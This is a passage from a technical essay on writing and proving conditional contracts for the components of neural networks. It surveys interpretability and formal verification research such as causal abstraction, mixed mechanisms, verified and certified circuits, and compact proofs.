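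The contract's assumption must still state which prompts it covers, and "subject-verb agreement" is evidently too broad. Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, which would separate the senator prompts from the teacher prompts. But if "the same circuit" means the same list of connections, the definition would also split the copying task into many tasks, because even repeated searches on the same kind of prompt return different lists. It would have to group prompts by whether their circuits transfer.

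## Specifications that state the context of use

Many of the contracts that came closest to holding had a condition attached. L5H1 is an induction head if at least two tokens match, head B writes nothing if head A has already written 3, and a circuit for subject-verb agreement works if the prompt comes from the right group of templates. A conditional specification makes such a condition part of the contract, which then has four parts:

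- Unit: the part of the network that the specification describes.
- Condition: what must be true of the context, such as the prompt or the state of other components.
- Assumption: what must be true of the vectors the unit receives.
- Guarantee: what the unit then does.

The specification for L5H1 applies when the last two or more tokens have appeared before in the same order. It assumes that earlier components have recorded this match in the residual stream as they normally do. It guarantees that the head attends mainly to the token that followed them last time.

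Formally, the condition C is another assumption, and a component M satisfies the specification if M ∩ C ∩ A ⊆ G. It helps to keep C separate from the assumption A because another component's contract can supply A, while C usually has to come from someone who knows how the model is being used. A condition on the prompt is shorthand for a claim about the vectors a unit receives, and nobody knows how to write that claim down. If the guarantee G concerns the model's answer, C also has to cover what later components do.

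### Several clauses for one unit

A unit with several jobs needs several clauses, and programmers often write contracts this way. One example from the *Frama-C-discuss mailing list archives* (Frama-C is a tool for checking C programs) is a function that searches an array for a value. Its contract has two cases:

- If some entry equals the value, the function returns the position of the first such entry.
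- If no entry does, it returns the array's length.

The contract also declares that the cases are complete (at least one applies to every permitted input) and disjoint (no two apply at once). Another message in the *Frama-C-discuss mailing list archives* explains that these declarations check the contract, not the code. In this example, the programmer wrote the first condition as "there is a k such that, if k is a valid position, entry k equals the value". Any k outside the array satisfies this condition, so the first case always applies. The disjointness check would reveal the mistake.

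Several clauses for one unit form a conjunction of contracts. Incer and colleagues give this rule for combining them:

(A₁, G₁) ∧ (A₂, G₂) = (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂)

As in the composition formula, each guarantee must first include everything outside its own assumption, which puts the contract in canonical form. For example, one clause guarantees that head B writes 0 if a is at least 3, and another that it writes 2.4 if a is 0. Intersecting "writes 0" and "writes 2.4" directly would leave nothing. In canonical form, the guarantees are "a is below 3, or head B writes 0" and "a is not 0, or head B writes 2.4". Their intersection requires the correct output in both cases and allows any output for other values of a. The combined assumption is that a is either 0 or at least 3, so the contract doesn't constrain head B's output when a = 1.5.

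Incer and colleagues also define an operation called merging, which intersects the assumptions. Merging is the wrong choice here because the merged assumption would require a to be both 0 and at least 3, which is impossible.

When the conditions of two clauses overlap, the unit must meet both guarantees in the overlap, which is impossible if the guarantees are incompatible. Clauses for a head with several jobs should therefore have either disjoint conditions or compatible guarantees.

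### What a condition can refer to

| Condition | Can we check it while the model runs? | Can we state it without describing the whole network? | How many inputs does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt follows a template or belongs to a task | Easily for a template, less reliably for a task | Yes | Few for a template, more for a task |
| The input comes from a certain distribution | Not for a single prompt | Yes, by naming the data | Often many, but usually only on average |
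| Another component is in a certain state | Yes, by reading its activation | Yes, if a few components are enough | Unknown until someone measures it |
| A known circuit is active | Yes, with extra computation | Partly, since we have to identify the circuit | Depends on the threshold for "active" |

A program can check whether a prompt follows a template by comparing text. But users rarely stick to templates, and a condition such as "the prompt asks for a sum" requires someone or something to classify the prompt. If another model does this, its mistakes become gaps in the specification.

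Researchers usually test a description on one collection of text, so conditions on the input distribution are common. These conditions are hard to check because the same sentence could come from a web page or from a worked example in a user's prompt. The evidence also tends to concern averages. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that patching experiments support claims about average effects over a set of prompts. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. One common pattern was generalising from a single distribution.

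A condition on another component's state, such as "Head A has written at least 3", is the easiest kind to use in a proof, because that component's own contract may guarantee it. Such conditions work best when a single component carries the signal, which doesn't seem true of some backup heads.

Checking whether a known circuit or mechanism is active takes more work. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) start with an algorithm that a model uses for a task and a subspace that holds one of the algorithm's variables. They copy the subspace's contents from a new prompt into several other prompts that the model answers correctly, then count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it usually does, the model probably computed the variable properly on the new prompt.

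They tested this method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks, each with two changes that made the model less accurate, such as typos or rephrased templates. In eight of the ten settings, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods they compared. When the names in the task with Mary and John came from another language, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time, compared with about 77% for the model's own confidence.

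The check takes a lot of computation, though, about 50 runs of the model with ten comparison prompts and a five-token answer. Huang and colleagues also tried a check that takes less computation, reading the variable with a linear classifier, but it generally did worse. Both checks require a fairly good account of the mechanism beforehand. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where little is known about the mechanism, neither did much better than the model's confidence.

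### Different algorithms for different inputs

If a description of a unit is right for only some inputs, we can look for those inputs and use another description for the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) does this for GPT-2 Small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The model solves all 1,000 such problems.

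Their candidate algorithms differ in what the model has computed by a given layer. The model might still hold X, Y and Z separately, have added two of them, or already have the full sum. For each candidate, they use DAS to find a subspace that holds the intermediate value and test it by swapping values between problems. Suppose the candidate adds X and Y first. On 4 + 2 + 8 the intermediate value is 6, and on 3 + 9 + 7 it is 12. If we copy the 12 into the first problem, the algorithm predicts 12 + 8 = 20. The swap succeeds if the network also outputs 20.

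In the first four layers, the model keeps the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it has the full sum. In between, every informative candidate is right on some swaps and wrong on others. Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign inputs to candidates:

1. For each candidate, test every pair of inputs in both directions. Give the pair a score of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
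2. Rank the inputs by their total scores.
3. Add inputs to a group in that order, as long as the average score of the pairs in the group stays above a chosen threshold.
4. Give the largest group to its candidate, remove those inputs, and repeat with the inputs that are left.
5. Assign whatever remains to a trivial model that makes no claim about intermediate steps.

A small example from the paper has eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4. One candidate gets five inputs, whose ten pairs have an average score of 0.45. The second candidate fails on every pair of the other three inputs, so these go to the trivial model. The combined description covers five of the eight inputs.

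The threshold sets a minimum for faithfulness, the share of swaps that turn out as predicted. Coverage (which Pîslar and colleagues call strength) is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Lowering the threshold allows larger groups, which can increase coverage but also allows more failed predictions. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and zero coverage.

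The trade-off was clearest in a second task with 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". When no swap was allowed to fail, single candidates covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a threshold of 80%, every candidate already covered all the inputs, so combining them didn't help. In the addition task, too, combinations helped mostly when the threshold was high.

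These are improvements, but the result isn't yet a useful conditional specification. The paper illustrates the idea with readable conditions, such as adding X and Y first if X is at most 3, but the algorithm returns lists of inputs. Making the lists for addition requires 999,000 swaps per candidate. A list is acceptable when there are only 1,000 possible inputs, but we can't use it to predict what the network will do with a sentence nobody has tested.

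The assignment also depends on swaps within a group, so it supports a claim about replacing a value with one from another input in the same group, but not with one from outside it. A contract based on these tests has to include that restriction.

### When mechanisms blend

Separate clauses work best if the model switches cleanly between mechanisms. It may instead use several at once, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found when they studied how models look up facts in a list. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model could find the answer in three ways:

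- Positional: pie is in the second clause, so return the name in the second clause.
- Lexical: find the clause that contains "pie" and return the name in it.
- Reflexive: follow a pointer that leads directly to "Ann".

Researchers built pairs of prompts for which the three mechanisms predict different answers, then patched the state at the last token from one prompt into the other. With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism alone explained the output of Gemma-2-2B at the start and end of the list, but only about 20% of the output in the middle.

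This suggests a short condition: "the positional mechanism determines the answer if the clause is near either end". But the change is gradual. The positional signal spreads over neighbouring clauses towards the middle, and the other mechanisms add to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used a single formula for the score of each clause i:

score(i) = w_pos × bell(i) + w_lex × [i is the lexical answer] + w_ref × [i is the reflexive answer]

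bell(i) is a bell curve centred on the positional answer, and each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The curve's width and the lexical and reflexive weights all depend on the position. For a list of 20 clauses, the formula has 44 fitted numbers and predicts 8,000 average distributions over the possible answers. On combinations not used for fitting, its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. A description with only the positional mechanism scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for guessing uniformly.

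A formula like this can be a better guarantee than a set of clauses with sharp boundaries, but it still needs to state the length of text up to which its fitted weights apply. Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional signal almost useless for most of the first half of the list. The 0.95 was also measured on averages over 150 patches, so the formula might predict individual answers less well.

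### A circuit that has to be active

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied a condition based on a circuit's activity. They gave 13 models the same addition and subtraction problems in digits and in words. The median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

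To find a model's numeric circuit, they compared problems such as 44 + 22 with the same problems after swapping plus and minus. They recorded the model's answers to both versions and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributes to preferring one answer over the other. The numeric circuit is the 1% of neurons with the highest average contributions on problems written in digits. For a problem written in words, they added up the contributions of these neurons. They call this total the loading and use it to measure how strongly the problem engages the numeric circuit.

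When the loading was low, the models almost always got the answer wrong. As the loading rose, accuracy improved, but the outcome became harder to predict. A yes-or-no outcome is hardest to predict when both possibilities are equally likely, so the models must often have failed even on problems that engaged the circuit strongly.

Made-up numbers for 1,000 problems show what this means for a specification:

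| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit engaged | 300 | 300 |
| Circuit not engaged | 4 | 396 |

About 99% of right answers come from problems that engage the circuit, so engagement is nearly necessary for success. It is far from sufficient, because the model still gets half of those problems wrong. "If the circuit is engaged, the answer is right" would therefore be a bad contract, while "if the circuit is not engaged, the answer is wrong" would hold 99% of the time. The second contract is useful as a warning, but we can't use it to prove that the arithmetic is correct.

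The four parts of a conditional specification suggest why engagement, which only meets the condition, isn't enough. Earlier components must also give the circuit the right inputs by turning "forty-four" into the right number, the circuit must compute the right sum, and later components must express it in words. Any of these steps could fail while the circuit is active, though the study doesn't test where the failures occur.

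The evidence that the circuit matters is fairly good. When de Varda and colleagues patched its neurons directly, the patches generally had more effect on problems the model got right. This was true in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and the relationship was much weaker for random neurons. But loading only moderately predicts accuracy on individual problems, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English and about 0.3 in the other two languages. "Close to necessary" describes problems with very low loading, and a contract would have to specify how low.

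The check takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and it doesn't require the correct answer. It does require the model's own answers to both versions of the problem, so it can flag a bad answer only after the model responds. A simpler signal may be enough for that purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty of the next-token prediction explained about as much of the variation in accuracy as loading did in English, and considerably more in Spanish and Italian. Loading still added information in all three languages, and unlike uncertainty, it indicates which part of the model failed.

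### The price of leaving inputs out

Suppose the clauses for each unit cover 92% of its inputs. That sounds good for one unit, but a proof that uses ten units needs all ten to be covered on the same input. If the gaps are independent, this happens on only

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%

of inputs. At worst, the gaps never overlap, and 1 − 10 × 0.08 = 20% remains. At best, they all fall on the same inputs, and the total stays at 92%.

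| Number of units | Gaps coincide | Gaps are independent | Gaps overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 92% | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | 92% | 43% | 20% |
| 13 | 92% | 34% | 0% |

For all ten units to be covered on at least 90% of inputs, each would need about 99% coverage, whether their gaps are independent or never overlap. At the 88% coverage from the logic task, ten units with independent gaps would all be covered on only 28% of inputs.

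Real gaps probably overlap partly, since a strange prompt is likely to fall outside the clauses of many units. Gaps also matter less if a proof concerns only one task, because the clauses then only have to cover that task's prompts. A gap is less dangerous than a false description, whose errors add up along a chain of layers. If no clause covers an input, we can refuse to draw a conclusion, but only if we can check the condition. Otherwise we won't know whether the input is in the 43% or the 57%.

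### Can enough conditions make any unit look stable?

We can easily write a true specification for any unit by choosing any guarantee and making the condition "the input is one of those on which the guarantee holds", but the specification is uninformative. If we add enough narrow clauses, we can even cover every input we have tested.

Similar problems arise elsewhere in interpretability. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm if the translation between them may be arbitrarily complicated. They got a perfect score on the task with two names using untrained language models with random weights.

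I think the objection is right about unrestricted conditions, but not about conditions in general. It matters how many conditions the researchers could have chosen from. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to select a subset of the 1,000 addition problems, so one of them could easily fit by accident. But there are only 27 rules of the form "X is at most k" for one of the three numbers, so if one of those fits well, luck is a much less likely explanation. Running the same search on a network with random weights would be a useful control, since conditions that cover just as much there can't reflect anything the model has learned.

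A useful condition should also work on inputs that weren't used to choose it. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add this test to the method of Pîslar and colleagues. They find a group of inputs on which a description works, then train a classifier to predict whether new inputs belong to the group.

They tried it on the positional mechanism in lists of ten clauses. A classifier that saw only the clause's position learned that the mechanism works for the first three clauses and the last one. Among new prompts that met this rule, 90% of swaps succeeded. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%. The position rule is easier to state and check, but it covers only 40% of prompts if questions are spread evenly over the list. The autoencoder classifier is more accurate, but a specification that uses it has to include the autoencoder and the classifier's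 weights.

A condition can predict new cases well and still make a poor specification, as another experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They trained a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B to hold the language spoken in a city, separately from facts such as its country. Only 14.3% of swaps succeeded overall, but about 98% succeeded within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, and a classifier predicted the groups for new cities with 90% accuracy. However, a swap between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a subspace that held nothing would pass almost every time. They therefore treat the result as a failure of the subspace. For a condition to be informative, the guaranteed value has to vary among the inputs that meet it.

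Sometimes the condition is a sign that the guarantee is wrong. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate "(p and q) or r" and looked for a subspace that holds the answer. One candidate worked on 78% of swaps, and it worked especially well when "p and q" was false, which is when the answer is the same as r. The subspace held r whether or not "p and q" was false, so "holds r" was the better specification and didn't need the condition.

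## Proving that a specification holds

Testing a condition on new prompts makes it less likely that the condition fits by accident, but the evidence still comes from samples. Suppose a specification holds on all of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts. Its failure rate is then probably below 0.1%, since a specification that failed on 0.1% of prompts would have only a 5% chance of passing every test. This bound applies only to prompts chosen in the same way, and the specification can still fail on a prompt designed to break it. Researchers check the four axioms of Palumbo and colleagues on samples, so the guarantees they give are also statistical.

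A proof covers every input in a stated region. The region is usually a small box, such as all images in which each pixel differs from a given photograph's by at most 0.01. There are too many such images to test, so a program called a verifier calculates with ranges. If a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b lies between 0 and 0.2, then a neuron that computes max(0, a − b) outputs a number between 0.7 and 1.1. The verifier computes such ranges through the whole network and checks whether the output ranges rule out a violation of the specification.

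The ranges are often wider than necessary. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two copies of x as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. The verifier can cut the region into pieces and try again, but this takes time, so a run can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

### The whole network as one component

Engineers normally write the contract for the entire network, as an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the assumption a precondition and the guarantee a postcondition.

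The 2018 proposal by Păsăreanu and colleagues, the source of the red-light example, starts with a finished network. They choose the regions for its contracts by grouping training inputs that lie close together and share a label. For inputs outside the proved regions, they propose run-time guards that switch the system to a fail-safe action. These guards are easy to build because they only have to measure the distance to some known points.

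Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, start instead with the safety requirement for the entire system and work out what the network has to satisfy. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the physical world and Φ the requirement. They split the proof into two parts:

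ψ(N)

for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Here ψ is the network's contract. A specialised solver proves the first part, and people prove the second in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. A language called Vehicle lets them write ψ once and translates it for both programs.

In one example, a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and a sensor reports the car's position across the road with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the current and previous readings and corrects the car's sideways velocity:

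next position = position + velocity + wind

next velocity = velocity + network output

The network's contract is:

- Assumption: both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.
- Guarantee: the output differs from (previous reading − 2 × current reading) by less than 1.25.

Substituting this guarantee into the two equations cancels the earlier positions and velocities. The next position then depends only on the latest change in the wind (at most 1), the sensor errors (at most 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.75) and the network's deviation (less than 1.25). These add up to less than 3, so the next reading is within 3.25 and meets the contract's assumption again. By induction, the car never leaves the road. Daggitt and colleagues point out that tools that analyse a network and its environment together rarely prove safety for more than a few hundred steps.

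They also proved that a network which chooses drug doses never causes an overdose in their model of a patient. Its contract requires the drug already in the blood plus the peak from the new dose to stay within a safe limit. The network has five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and one output. They trained it to satisfy the contract. The part of the proof outside the network takes about 1,200 lines. The theorem prover doesn't check the solver's part, so the result depends on both the solver and Vehicle being correct.

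The network's boundary is a convenient place for a contract because the values there represent physical quantities, such as positions and doses. The second part of the proof also holds for any network that satisfies ψ, so engineers who retrain the network only have to rerun the solver. But the contract doesn't identify which parts of the network produce the behaviour, and Daggitt and colleagues regard a network as having no meaningful parts. A language model's boundary is also much less convenient, because its inputs are texts and nobody knows how to write "the answer is honest" as an inequality between logits.

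### Conditions on a layer

Inside a network, a contract can apply between two layers. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) look for patterns of neurons in one layer that are on (above zero) or off and that imply a certain answer. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, p and q, and the scores for two classes are p − q and q − p. Whenever p is on and q is off, the first class wins, whatever the input was. This pattern is a precondition for the answer, and proving that it implies the answer involves only the part of the network after that layer.

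Let A be a region of inputs, σ a pattern and B an answer. Then

if A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B, then A ⇒ B

This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one proof shows that the earlier layers satisfy σ and another assumes σ to check the later layers. To find candidate patterns, Gopinath and colleagues record which neurons are on for each of many inputs, then train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these records. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern for the solver to check.

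One test of this approach used a network that gives drones turning advice and has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The solver needed 31 minutes to prove one property directly, but only 7 minutes when the proof was split at the fifth layer. The split proof required constraining 48 of that layer's 50 neurons, so the contract hardly summarises the layer. For two harder properties, the best pattern matched only 69% and 58% of the relevant training inputs, so it couldn't link the two halves of the proof by itself.

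*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the method into a tool that also allows thresholds other than zero. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. But this rule applies to the last layer, which has one neuron per digit. It requires the neuron for 5 to exceed about 2,203 and eight of the other nine to stay below about 1,779, so it nearly restates the network's answer. A rule for the digit 2 constrains 15 of the 32 neurons in the previous layer. For that rule, the solver ruled out six of the nine wrong digits and timed out on the other three. The rule covered only 18% of the relevant test images.

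They also extracted rules from CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, but did not prove them. One rule was meant to identify images that CLIP classifies correctly. It had no exceptions in the training data, but CLIP correctly classified only 67% of the test images that matched it. The decision tree had 263,168 activation values to choose from and fewer than 500 images, so it could easily find a rule that fitted those images by chance.

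### Circuits that hold over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove contracts for circuits. Let f_G(z) be the full network's output on input z. Let f_C(z | α) be the output when only the circuit C computes normally and the activations of all other components are set to α. They define two properties for a region Z and a tolerance δ:

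- C is input-robust if |f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z, with α fixed in advance, for example at zero.
- C is patching-robust if |f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for each example x, whatever values α the other components take on some input in Z.

Patching robustness is a contract about the rest of the network:

- Assumption: the input is x, and the other components have values that they could take on some input in Z.
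- Guarantee: the answer is within δ of the full network's.

An ordinary circuit test checks whether a specification holds for one replacement value at a time. VPD's adversarial search looks for the most damaging ablations but can't show that it has found them all. A verifier can show that none have been missed within the stated region.

Verifiers normally analyse one network, but these properties involve comparing two, so Hadad and colleagues combine two copies into a single larger network. For input robustness, both copies receive the same z, but one runs in full and the other runs only the circuit. The verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the full copy receives z and the circuit copy receives x. Extra connections feed the full copy's activations for all components outside the circuit into the circuit copy, and the verifier compares the result with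 the known value of f_G(x).

To find a circuit, they remove components one at a time, much as ACDC does with connections, but keep a removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the bound only on the example images. Each search used three images of one class. For TaxiNet, a network that helps steer aircraft on the ground, each search used three images on which the network's error was small. These are the results for input robustness:

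| Network | Components | Largest change per pixel | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size of proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
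| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a second. More than half of the circuits they found broke the bound somewhere in the region, even though the changed images can look almost identical to the originals. Adding a few components usually fixed this.

For patching robustness, the comparison is with circuits that passed when the other components were set to zero or to their averages:

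| Network | Largest change per pixel | Robust circuits from zero patching | Robust circuits from mean patching | Size of proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.01 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 12 minutes |
| Objects | 0.03 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 90 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 0.005 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 48 minutes |
| Runway images | 0.01 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 3 minutes |

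The percentages leave out cases where the verifier ran out of time, which was 31% of the cases for CIFAR-10.

Each proof covers only tiny boxes around three inputs or, for patching, those inputs alone with a small range of values elsewhere in the network. Proving a circuit for three pictures of a 7 therefore doesn't establish a contract for recognising sevens in general. A contract's assumption is also hard to broaden without including most of the network in the circuit. When the researchers allowed each pixel in the digit images to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average input-robust circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons.

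The comparison also depends on which guarantee is required. In the first table, the bound for digits lets the logit of the right class change by up to 2, which doesn't ensure that this class still has the highest logit. The researchers also tried requiring the right class to keep half its lead over the runner-up. By this standard, 73% of the sampled digit circuits were robust, compared with 19.2% under the first bound.

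### Several correct circuits at once

A proof that one circuit works doesn't make it the only one. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Six components feed into an exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. The circuit {v₁} also outputs x₂, as does each circuit that pairs v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) equals x₂. These five circuits are correct on every input, and none contains a smaller correct circuit. {v₁} shares no component with the other four.

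A circuit described as "minimal" may still contain a smaller correct circuit. For example, the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is correct and fails if we remove any single component, so a search that removes one component at a time could stop there. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves {v₁}, which is also correct.

The search gets stuck because adding a component can break a correct circuit. For example, {v₂, v₄} is correct but {v₂, v₃, v₄} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if three conditions hold:

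- The circuit has to be both input-robust and patching-robust.
- The region for patching has to include the region for inputs.
- Any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region has to be one that a single input there could produce.

If a circuit works whatever the other components do, it also works when one of them computes its normal value. Under these conditions, removing one component at a time leads to a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. But the condition on mixtures is very demanding, and different removal orders can still lead to different circuits.

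### Circuits that survive a change of examples

The circuit that a search returns also depends on the examples researchers give it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, limit how much a few changed examples can affect the result. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example with probability p, and search for a circuit using the rest.
2. Do this 1,000 times and count how often each component is selected.
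3. Include a component if it is selected in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is left out in more than a share τ. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

They state that, with 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude components stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

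Suppose someone adds r examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all of them, and the search uses only the original examples. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, which gives the formula.

In the main image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, so r was 1 and the guarantee covered a change to only one example. Larger sets of examples tolerate more deletion, and r reached 59 in some tests.

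As far as I can see, the formula guarantees that a component keeps its majority, but not that it stays in the circuit. Suppose a component wins just over 95% of the votes, and a new example prevents its selection whenever that example isn't deleted. The component's share falls to about 0.6 × 95% = 57%, which is still a majority, but step 3 would now abstain.

Hadad and colleagues fix a circuit and prove that it matches the network on a region of inputs. Anani and colleagues instead certify how the search for a circuit responds to different examples. Their guarantee doesn't require the circuit to be right, so a search that always returned the same arbitrary circuit would satisfy it.

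The certified circuits were smaller than those from the original search. On the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, they had 13% of the connections instead of 30%, and both kinds of circuit were 100% accurate. The image results are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, so the circuits disagree with the network on most of these images. They may be good at detecting their class, but they don't satisfy the contract "this subgraph gives the model's answer".

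### How understanding shortens a proof

Researchers can also use an explanation of a network's parts to prove a property of the whole network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. They wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it guaranteed.

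The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. For lists of five numbers, each with 100 possible values, that means 10 billion cases. But these models find the answer by attending mostly to the largest number. How strongly they attend to it depends mainly on that number, the next largest and the last one in the list. A proof can therefore group the lists by these three numbers and bound the worst case in each group, which leaves at most a million groups to check.

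Further knowledge allows even shorter proofs, but the guarantees get weaker:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed (normalised) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 2⁴⁰ | 99.9% |
| Group lists by three numbers | about 2²⁵ | 98.5% |
| Analyse each path through the model separately | about 2²¹ | 83.2% |
| Also approximate the attention calculation | about 2²¹ | 40.7% |

Grouping the lists reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about 30,000, with little loss of accuracy. The last step is more surprising, because the approximation seems excellent. A single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, describes nearly the whole attention calculation, with a strength of about 7,440 compared with about 15 for the next strongest pattern.

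But the model stores this calculation as a product of four matrices. To save computation, the proof approximates each matrix separately instead of multiplying them out, which leaves small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose there are 100 such errors of up to 0.02 each. If their signs are random, they typically add up to 0.2 or less, but in the worst case they add up to 2. If the right answer leads by 1, the model is almost certainly right, but a worst-case proof fails unless it can show that the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key challenge for the method.

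*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends proofs like these as a general test of explanations, because a good explanation should allow a tighter bound for the same amount of computation, or the same bound for less. The paper cites two later studies that use the method. One, by Wilson Wu and others, examines networks that learn group operations, which are still small mathematical tasks.

### The largest models so far

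| Kind of proof | What it establishes | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-network contract | The output is acceptable on every input in a region | Networks with around a million parameters |
| Layer precondition | A pattern in one layer implies the answer | A network with 300 hidden neurons |
| Input- or patching-robust circuit | The circuit matches the network over a region | Image networks with roughly 200,000 to 270,000 parameters |
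| Compact proof | Accuracy over all inputs is at least a stated level | Small transformers trained on mathematical tasks |
| Certified circuit | A few changed examples can't reverse a majority vote on a component | GPT-2 Small, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer |

Certified Circuits works on much larger models than the other methods because it only reruns the search, without analysing the network's calculations. The other methods have to bound those calculations, and Hadad and colleagues note that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. None of these methods has yet proved a contract for the behaviour of a head, feature or circuit in a general-purpose language model.
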